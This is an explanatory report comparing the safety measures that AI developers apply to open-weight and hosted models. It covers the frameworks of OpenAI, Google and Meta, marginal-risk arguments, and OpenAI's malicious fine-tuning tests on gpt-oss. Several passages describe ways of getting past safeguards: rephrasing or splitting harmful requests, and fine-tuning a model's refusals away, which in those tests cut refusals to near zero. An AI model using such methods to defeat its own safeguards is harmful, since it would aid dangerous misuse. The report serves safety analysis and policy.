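# AI developers that release both open-weight and closed models, and the different safety rules they apply to each

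## Open-weight and hosted models, and the companies that offer both

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. A hosted model is closed if only the developer and its chosen hosts can obtain the weights. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Meta have each offered both open-weight and closed models, sometimes under separate names. For example, Google sells access to Gemini and publishes Gemma, and OpenAI sells access to its GPT models and publishes gpt-oss.

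Companies apply different safety measures to their open-weight and hosted models, partly because they cannot filter requests to copies of a model that other people run. It is less clear whether this explains the whole difference, because a company's open-weight and hosted models often also differ in capability and in how they earn money.

### What a download hands over

To produce text, a language model's software turns a request into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The code for this is fairly short. Most of the differences between models, including their knowledge and their tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights.

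The files are large, but some of the models can run on consumer devices. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists gpt-oss-120b at 117 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are used to compute each token. Meta's Muse Spark is about seven times the size of gpt-oss-120b but can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The smallest models on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page run on a phone without a network connection.

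Someone who has the files can run the model without telling anybody and pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, to make it better at a task or change its style. Fine-tuning can also remove protections, since a trained refusal is a pattern in the weights like any other. The developer can take the files off its own page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a fault discovered after release remains in those copies.

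An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may keep the training code and data private, and usually does so with the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard open-source definition. Outsiders can probe such a model as much as they like, but they cannot readily check what hazardous material it was trained on. Licence terms also vary. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Other licences may forbid certain uses, but a copy of the model will still run if someone breaks those terms.

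Every request to a hosted model passes through the operator's computers. The operator can log and read requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who the customer is, ban accounts, fix a fault for all users at once, and withdraw the model. These provider-side safeguards work only while someone operates the model as a service. Weight-level safeguards, such as refusal training and removing hazardous material from the training data, are built into the model and are copied with it.

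Many people use open-weight models through companies that host the weights and sell access. Artificial Analysis counts fifteen API providers for gpt-oss-120b. Each provider can add its own filters, but the model's Apache licence does not require them. A customer blocked by one host's filters can try the fourteen others, or rent a machine and run the model without a host. Running it that way takes some money and skill, which slows down a casual misuser more than a well-funded one. In the developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and 23% named the difficulty of deployment.

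### One harmful request, followed twice

Suppose someone reads that a widely used file-transfer program has a serious flaw. They want a model to write a working attack on companies that have not yet installed the patch.

Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model first needs an account. The provider can require a payment card or an identity document, and it can refuse anyone it has banned before. It can also set stricter requirements for access to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Someone who doesn't qualify for that access can still send a request to a general model, but an input classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, can block it before it reaches the main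 model.

If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or it may lack the knowledge to answer if the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data. If it starts to answer, an output classifier can check the text as it appears and cut it off. The user might then split the job into innocent-looking pieces and send them over a week. Usage monitoring, which looks across many conversations, can connect the pieces, and the provider can close the user's account. If other people start using the same trick, the provider can change the filters, retrain the model or switch it off.

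Any of these safeguards can fail, since people disguise requests and open second accounts. But someone trying to misuse a hosted model has to get past several of them in turn, and being stopped by any one may alert the provider.

When a model can be downloaded, safeguards can begin before the user does anything. The developer can test the model, remove hazardous training data, train it to refuse certain requests, or decide not to release it. If the developer does release it, users can download the files from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, where OpenAI's gpt-oss became available in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). The site can ask for a login or take a page down, but the user needs only one completed download and can also get copies elsewhere.

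Now suppose he types the same request into an open-weight model on his own machine, where nobody else reads it. The model may still refuse, because its refusal training is part of the weights he downloaded, but he can rephrase the request a thousand times without losing an account, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. There is no output filter unless he installs one. If the developer finds the weakness a month later and publishes a better version, he still has the old one. Only the companies that install the repair, their security staff, and the police can still stop him, and none of them is involved with the model.

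The operator of a hosted model can correct mistakes after release, which the publisher of open weights mostly cannot do. This is the best reason to expect developers to treat the two differently, and it suggests that an open-weight model needs more work before release to make up for the control its developer gives up.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and cards

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for acting on the results. Residual risk is the risk that the developer judges to remain once its protections are in place.

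Frameworks commonly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated protections become necessary. OpenAI calls two such levels "High" and "Critical". CNA reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity, up from High for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model, the tests run on it and their results. A system card does the same for the model and the product around it, including filters and monitoring. OpenAI wrote a model card for gpt-oss, which is appropriate because other people build the systems in which an open-weight model runs.

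That card describes a test called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which OpenAI's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker with a downloaded copy might, to find out how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model still did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It found that on most of the biological evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss without any such training.

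### The four companies in late 2026

OpenAI's newest general-purpose open-weight model still appears to be gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. All the launches on OpenAI's release list from late September to early November 2026 are hosted products. OpenAI announced its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

Google's newest general-purpose Gemma model is Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion weights and which Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented in June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Google DeepMind has since built CellGemma, a specialised model that predicts how cells respond to drugs. Razzaq (2026) reported in December, in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, that it is also based on Gemma 4, which makes it unlikely that a Gemma 5 release has gone unnoticed. Among Google's hosted models, PYMNTS's *Google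 Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 28 October.

Mistral and Meta have each offered a model in both hosted and open-weight form. Mistral put its flagship, Large 4, into public preview in early October. It released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta released the weights of Muse Spark, previously a hosted model, on 15 October. The same day, it announced two hosted models, which it called its most capable to date, in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. It introduced a small hosted model in November in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

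The scores in the table come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Company | Newest open-weight model | Licence | Score | Newest hosted models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (5 August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 62 |
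| Google | Gemma 4 12B (3 June 2026); the largest Gemma 4 is the 31B | unconfirmed | 4 (31B) | Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October 2026) | 60 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (29 October 2026) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | Large 4 preview (October 2026), since opened; no current closed model confirmed | unconfirmed |
| Meta | Muse Spark (15 October 2026) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | Muse Ember (9 November 2026); Muse Wonder Full (15 October 2026) | 36 (Ember) |

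It matters that the scores come from the same version. On version 4.3, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. On version 5, the gap was 12 points, or 26 counting only models whose weights had already been released. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon come from a minor revision, 5.0.1, which seems to have had little effect, since Carbon scored 59 at launch and 60 after the revision. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gives that model a score of 4, which is probably also from version 5.

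Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) gives Meta's Muse Ember a score of 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. Muse Wonder Full finished outside the top five in the October comparison, where the sixth-placed model scored 50, so it scored at most 50. The best score for any open-weight model at the time was 32, twelve days after Meta released the weights of Muse Spark, so Muse Spark is unlikely to have scored higher.

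The index is hard, and weak models score close together near the bottom. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b tie at 4, but Gemma has 1451 and gpt-oss 1354 on Google DeepMind's own chart of Arena scores, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The index also measures useful work, so a developer needs separate tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological or cyber risk.

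### Access, money or capability

A company might protect two of its models differently because of how users access them, how each model earns money, or how capable each one is. If access is the cause, every company would drop safeguards when it releases a model's weights and keep them on hosted models, even weak ones. If capability is the cause, a weak model would get light treatment even if it is hosted, and a strong model would get heavy testing even if its weights are open. If money is the cause, two companies with equally capable models on the same terms of access would still protect them differently, depending on what each company sells.

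OpenAI and Google are poor test cases on their own because their flagships score 58 and 56 points higher than their open-weight models. Lighter safety rules for gpt-oss or Gemma could be due to the weights being downloadable or to the models being less capable. The OpenAI models also differ in age. GPT-6.2 Astra came out fifteen months after gpt-oss-120b, so the gap was different when gpt-oss was released. Comparing gpt-oss with a small hosted model, GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28 in Mint's figures, leaves a smaller gap.

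Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark are more informative cases because the same model, or nearly the same, went from hosted to open. Any protections lost in that change were not lost because the model had become weaker. Mistral's model had become stronger; Stanciuc reports that the extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence.

Money is the hardest of the three to isolate. Identity checks and usage monitoring protect revenue as well as guarding against dangerous use. OpenAI told CNA that it sees more attempts at misuse, including by groups that try to distil its models, that is, to train a rival model on their answers. Banning such an account protects the company's business and perhaps the public as well. Open-weight releases have a commercial side too. Mistral promotes Large 4 to customers who want to run a model on their own machines, and those customers would have to run for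 themselves several of the safeguards that a hosted provider would apply.

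## What the written safety frameworks say about releasing weights

OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish a safety framework, and each of them mentions open release somewhere in it. (Mistral is subject to European rules, which are a separate matter.)

A developer may promise to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model above a capability threshold. If those safeguards work only on servers that the developer controls, it cannot publish the model's weights and keep its promise. To publish them, it would need either an exception in the framework or a substitute safeguard that is part of the weights and hard to remove. Google has written an exception. Meta has described the kind of attacker that a substitute would have to withstand. OpenAI has done neither, so readers have to work out what its rules imply.

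### The current versions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also at version 2, dates from 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

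The 2025 version still seems to be the latest available. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time, and its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 framework. The company had added a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. That document does not replace the first, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

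### Which models the frameworks cover

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risk. OpenAI gives the example of a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as "releasing weights", if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A hosted model that OpenAI has already cleared may therefore need a second review before anyone can download it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers the model.

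A footnote relaxes the rule for models that OpenAI derives from others, for example by distilling a large model into a smaller one. If the larger model was below the High threshold, the smaller one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable. This could matter for open weights, because distillation is a common way to make small models that people can run themselves. The larger model may have been found to be below the threshold as a hosted model, in tests without fine-tuning, which is weaker evidence about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI does not say whether the footnote applies when it plans to publish the smaller model's weights.

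Google's framework covers only frontier models, which it defines as models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The framework never mentions Gemma, which is far less capable than Gemini and so, on the most natural reading, falls outside it. For models that are not at the frontier, Google says only that it may run a preliminary check to see whether they need a full assessment. Google's clause on open release is the most explicit of the three companies', but it may not apply to any of Google's current open-weight models.

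Meta counts a model as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Meta is the only one of the three developers to define both "closed release", in which people use a model through Meta's products, and "open release", in which outsiders receive the weights. It lists a move from closed to open release, such as Muse Spark's in October, as an occasion to update the model's preparedness report, which Meta publishes with each frontier release to describe the model's risks, tests and safeguards.

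### How an open release changes the tests

Someone who downloads a model can train it further, so testing the model only as released may understate what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and says it would add steps such as fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". It treats any single result as a lower bound on what people might later achieve with the model.

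Before Meta publishes a model's weights, or offers a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, it trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable it could become. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text. Meta counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and does not have to test it further. If the score reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and holds back the release until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines with standard defences.

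Meta repeats this test for each way of releasing the model. For a hosted model it adds tools and supporting software, and for open weights it also adds fine-tuning. In an invented example, a model might solve 70% of the exercises with tools and 80% after fine-tuning. On this test alone, Meta could host the model but not yet publish its weights. The same weights can therefore have two ratings, one for each form of release.

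Google says that it tests models with added software, computing power and "other augmentations", which might include further training, but it does not mention fine-tuning as a test. It also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into measuring them, so it concludes that its evaluations should be conservative.

### Why OpenAI's rules are hard to square with a download

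OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach its High threshold or above. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice. Before releasing a model at High in either field, OpenAI must have both safeguards against misuse and security controls, which protect the weights and the company's systems from intruders.

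To meet the misuse requirement, OpenAI must address every plausible route to severe harm. It can do this by showing that users cannot draw out the dangerous ability, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring requires an operator, and people who download the weights can run the model without one. OpenAI also cannot establish that anonymous downloaders are trustworthy, but it lists releasing weights among the kinds of access it might vary by user, so it could give the weights to a few vetted partners.

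For a public download, the remaining claim is that users cannot draw out the ability. Some of the methods OpenAI lists to support it, such as refusal training and removing hazardous knowledge, are weight-level safeguards. Another, activation steering, changes a model's internal signals while it runs, so it depends on the person running the model.

On paper, OpenAI could publish a model above High if it showed that the model's safeguards survive determined fine-tuning. But if removing the knowledge worked that well, the model would probably score below High in the fine-tuning tests and would not need the safeguards.

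The security requirement is even harder to meet. OpenAI writes that access to its models, especially those at High, "must be strictly limited", whereas a public download gives anyone access. Taken literally, this rules out publishing any model at High, including one that is at High only in AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI specifically requires only security controls. OpenAI never states this conclusion. It could avoid it by arguing that controls against theft have no purpose once it has decided to give the weights away, but it doesn't argue this. At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so publication should not come up before then.

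Most of the protections in OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, also depend on whoever operates the model. It lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, and only alignment is a property of the weights.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the forum LessWrong, criticises the 2025 version as a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. That omission is more serious for open weights than for a hosted model, because OpenAI cannot correct an overconfident judgement after releasing the weights.

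### Google's exception

Google writes that it guards its weights because releasing them "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". It calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and recommends a level of security for the weights of any model that reaches one. But it can set that recommendation aside if it judges "that the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

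This exception applies only to the requirement that a model reaching a misuse threshold have adequate security for its weights. Such a model also needs what Google calls deployment mitigations, which must reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level, and that requirement has no exception for open release. The mitigations Google lists include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and the patching of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its refusal training). Only the safety training would still be present after a download, and Google says users may be able to remove it.

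Google would therefore need another reason to call the remaining risk acceptable. Its framework allows it to consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker protections. Google also considers how widely it plans to release the model. This counts against open weights, because Google regards small, private releases as less risky than large, public ones.

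Google gives no method for weighing the benefits of open release against the risks, and it sets no upper limit on the exception. It repeats the exception for models that speed up AI research, including one that could do the work of any team improving AI capabilities at Google. For that level it otherwise recommends "exceptional security". The framework would permit Google to publish such a model, though there is no sign that Google wants to.

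### Meta's attacker who can retrain the model

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the rule "Do not release" for high-risk models. In version 2, Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", if the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also changed the main standard for rating a model high-risk from whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario to whether it could substantially contribute to one. As a result, more models are likely to be rated high-risk, but the rating no longer prevents their release.

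The new rule could be almost as strict as the old one for open weights. When Meta checks whether its mitigations work, it considers the attacks that each form of release allows. Attackers can use carefully written API requests to try to get round a hosted model's refusals, but with open weights they can also change the model's behaviour "through continued training". Refusals that an attacker can train away would fail that check, so Meta would have to keep a high-risk model closed unless it found a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Meta does not state this conclusion, but it follows from its rules.

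The form of release can affect a model's risk rating. Meta rates a model "critical", its highest rating, if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk "in the proposed deployment context". A plan to publish the weights could therefore raise a model's rating from "high" to "critical", because it removes mitigations that a host could have used.

One of Meta's example figures, for BioTIER, is more lenient. BioTIER tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, and Meta's criteria for release include a refusal or safe answer in at least 80% of cases, or at least 40% when the tester uses common techniques for getting round refusals. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of requests that use these techniques. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer about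 94% of the time, and nobody would notice repeated attempts on a downloaded copy. Meta says it may raise the standard where the form of release increases the risk, but doesn't say by how much.

### Who decides

All three companies make the decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and does not say who belongs to it.

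None of the frameworks includes a separate approval step for publishing weights or requires anyone outside the company to agree. OpenAI's board can act as a check on a hosted model even after release, because the company can take the model offline if the board objects. With open weights, the board would have to step in before release.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI and Google rely on an argument about marginal risk when they take other companies' models into account. The best-known academic source for this argument is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They objected to studies that measured what an open model could tell an attacker without checking what the same person could find with a search engine or a closed model. They proposed that researchers first describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing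 defences, and then look for evidence of what open models add. They presented this as a way to assess evidence, and found that the research so far was too thin to show how large the marginal risk was.

As an argument for releasing a particular model, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A release is harmful only if it leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise.
2. What would have happened otherwise depends on the tools people already have, including other models.
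3. Those tools already give attackers almost as much help as the new model would.
4. The release therefore adds little risk.
5. The release also has benefits, for example for researchers and for people who want to keep their data on their own machines.
6. If the benefits are greater than the added risk, the developer should release the model.

The first premise is plausible to anyone who judges a release by its consequences. Some people would reject it because they think a company is responsible for what its product helps someone do, even if a rival's product would have helped just as much.

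The second premise does not specify which tools count. A hosted model is a poor comparison for an open release, because its provider can repair or withdraw it. Google compares its models with "other publicly available models" without distinguishing hosted from downloadable ones. It could therefore defend a permanent release by pointing to a weakness in a rival's hosted model that the rival might soon fix.

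The third premise is a factual claim that developers can test, but similar test scores for a new model and an old one are not enough to confirm it. The new model might provide no more knowledge than the old one but be cheaper to run or easier for a beginner to use, so more people could misuse it.

The companies also differ in how they may use the argument. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If that developer has published weights, a hosted OpenAI model would easily meet the last condition, since even basic monitoring is more than the other developer has. To publish weights itself, OpenAI would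 have to show that the safeguards built into its weights were more protective than the other developer's.

Google considers other companies' models as one factor when it estimates the remaining risk. It gives the example of a rival model at the same threshold with less effective protections than Google's. It does not promise to tell the public when it has relied on such a comparison.

Meta's framework has no clause that lets the company lower its safeguards because of a rival. Meta compares each new model with a group of similar ones, mainly to anticipate risks and choose tests. Rivals' models could still affect the outcome through Meta's uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people who have the new model with a control group without it. Meta allows the control group to use "existing AI models". As those models improve, the control group will do better and the new model will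 appear to add less, even if it is more dangerous than any earlier model.

### Small steps across a fixed threshold

An invented example shows what can happen when developers use the marginal-risk argument repeatedly. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 people who try to make a certain weapon succeed without AI. Five companies then publish the weights of one model each, one after another, and each model raises the number of successes by 20. Each company follows a comparison rule, which allows a release if the model adds no more than 30 successes to the number with the best model already available. The table also shows the outcome under a fixed rule, which forbids any model that adds 90 or more successes to the number without AI.

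| Model | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added to the previous figure | Added to the figure without AI | Comparison rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| A | 30 | 20 | 20 | release | release |
| B | 50 | 20 | 40 | release | release |
| C | 70 | 20 | 60 | release | release |
| D | 90 | 20 | 80 | release | release |
| E | 110 | 20 | 100 | release | do not release |

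Each company can truthfully say that it added little, but the number of successes is now eleven times what it was. Smaller increases would only delay this growth. If each release adds an amount *a* and the fixed limit is *T* above the starting point, it takes *T*/*a* releases, rounded up, to reach the limit. Here *T*/*a* is 90/20, or 4.5, so the fifth release crosses the limit.

The example also shows why the argument is persuasive to each company. If the developer of model E withholds the model, there will be 90 successes instead of 110. That prevents only 20 of the 100 successes AI has added, and not for long if another company publishes a similar model a month later.

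If the fixed limit were OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI's clause would not help it publish model E first, because the clause applies only after another developer has released a system at High or above, and model D is still below the limit. Google's wording is looser in a summary of its process, where the company reasons that a release probably adds little risk if other models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations". That is arguably true of model D, but Google's more detailed example requires the rival model to have reached the same threshold.

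Once someone has published model E, either company could use the comparison to justify releasing a model F, and then a model G. OpenAI would have to judge each time that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but it might reasonably decide that 20 more successes on top of 110 were not a meaningful increase. Its promise to be more protective than the rival would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the models could still become more capable.

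### Keeping a fixed threshold as well

A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that a developer could make the comparison and also keep a fixed threshold. The developer of model E would then report that the model adds 20 successes compared with the previous model and brings the total added by AI to 100. That total would trigger the developer's safeguards, however small the increase was.

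OpenAI, Google and Meta already have most of what this requires. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, and Google compares misuse to what would be possible without generative AI. In its scenarios for cyberattacks and large-scale fraud, Meta asks whether a model makes the crime much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". None of these baselines changes when a rival publishes a better model. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it used both a fixed baseline and a comparison with other developers' models.

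The two measures conflict only when a model is above the threshold but adds little to what is already available. OpenAI and Google both use a fixed starting point to decide whether a model is dangerous, but in that case a rival's release can reduce the safeguards they require. To stop the series in the example, a developer would have to treat the threshold as a limit on open release whatever its rivals had done.

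If a model like E is already on thousands of computers, a company that follows such a limit and keeps its own version closed may prevent very little harm, and researchers and security staff lose a tool they could have used. The limit does the most good before anyone has crossed the threshold, when it keeps the company from being the first to do so.

It also does more good if many companies observe it. Google likewise expects its recommended security levels to be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since called for industry-wide capability thresholds, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Their proposal concerns developing very capable systems,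 which is a separate decision from publishing weights. If developers agreed on similar thresholds for open release and kept to them, a company whose model exceeded one would have fewer careless rivals to cite as a reason for publishing.

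## The malicious fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious fine-tuning (MFT) tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The fine-tuned model improved at some biology tasks and barely changed in cybersecurity. In both fields it mostly scored below o3, a hosted model from earlier in 2025 that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold.

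Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the danger by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Refusal rates do not measure what a model could do after fine-tuning.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, knows how to train models, can collect specialised data and can spend, for example, a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They excluded attackers who could build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which makes sense because such attackers would not need OpenAI's weights.

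The difference in cost between retraining gpt-oss and the original training run may be small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could pay for that computing, but would still lack the data, the experience and the money for the earlier experiments.

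The researchers were better equipped than most real attackers would be. They used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and some of their datasets took more expertise to build than a novice is likely to have. If they could not raise gpt-oss to High, an attacker with fewer resources working at the same time probably could not either.

Most of the retraining used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively this way, so the researchers expected the retraining to improve particular skills but not to raise general ability much. They used a near-final version of the model and ran it at its highest reasoning setting. They published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the retrained models.

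### Removing the refusals

The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests so that it would stop refusing them. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and earlier research had shown several ways to make them.

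OpenAI therefore had to judge the model by what it could do once it no longer refused.

### Biology

The researchers then tried to make the model more capable. They gave it a web browser, which had improved the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models, and trained it to search while it reasoned. They also trained it on specialist questions. In early experiments the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they built extra training data for that skill.

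They measured the results mainly with four sets of questions:

- Biorisk Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it, like the tacit knowledge set, with the firm Gryphon Scientific.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure with a mistake in it and the result of following it. The model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure.
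- TroubleshootingBench works in a similar way but uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that do not appear online.

Most of the questions do not ask for anything openly malicious, and only Gryphon Free Response drew many refusals. The other question sets test skills that both ordinary biologists and someone making a weapon would need.

For comparison, the researchers tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. They also tested a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous job into harmless-looking requests.

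The table gives the scores, in per cent, from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The Chinese models had no browser and were not retrained.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| – refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| – refusals removed, browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
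| – refusals removed, browser, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The human scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, while the 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile among twelve scientists with PhDs. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the models and warn that some are several points wide, so a difference of one or two points means little.

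Removing the refusals produced the largest change, from 0 to 62.5 on Gryphon Free Response, and required no new knowledge. The browser then added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge. The specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. On ProtocolQA, the kind of task the researchers had built extra data for, the final score was only 1.7 points above the original.

The retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the two tests of knowledge and clearly behind it on the two tests of troubleshooting, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. (The researchers write that it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge. The scores in the table put it about one point behind, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. The difference is too small to matter either way.)

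At least one of the Chinese models matched the retrained gpt-oss on each test of knowledge. On troubleshooting, the retrained gpt-oss beat the best of them by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 points on TroubleshootingBench. Even the original gpt-oss led them on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further sets of questions with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the retrained gpt-oss by hand and, according to OpenAI, found it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

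### Cybersecurity

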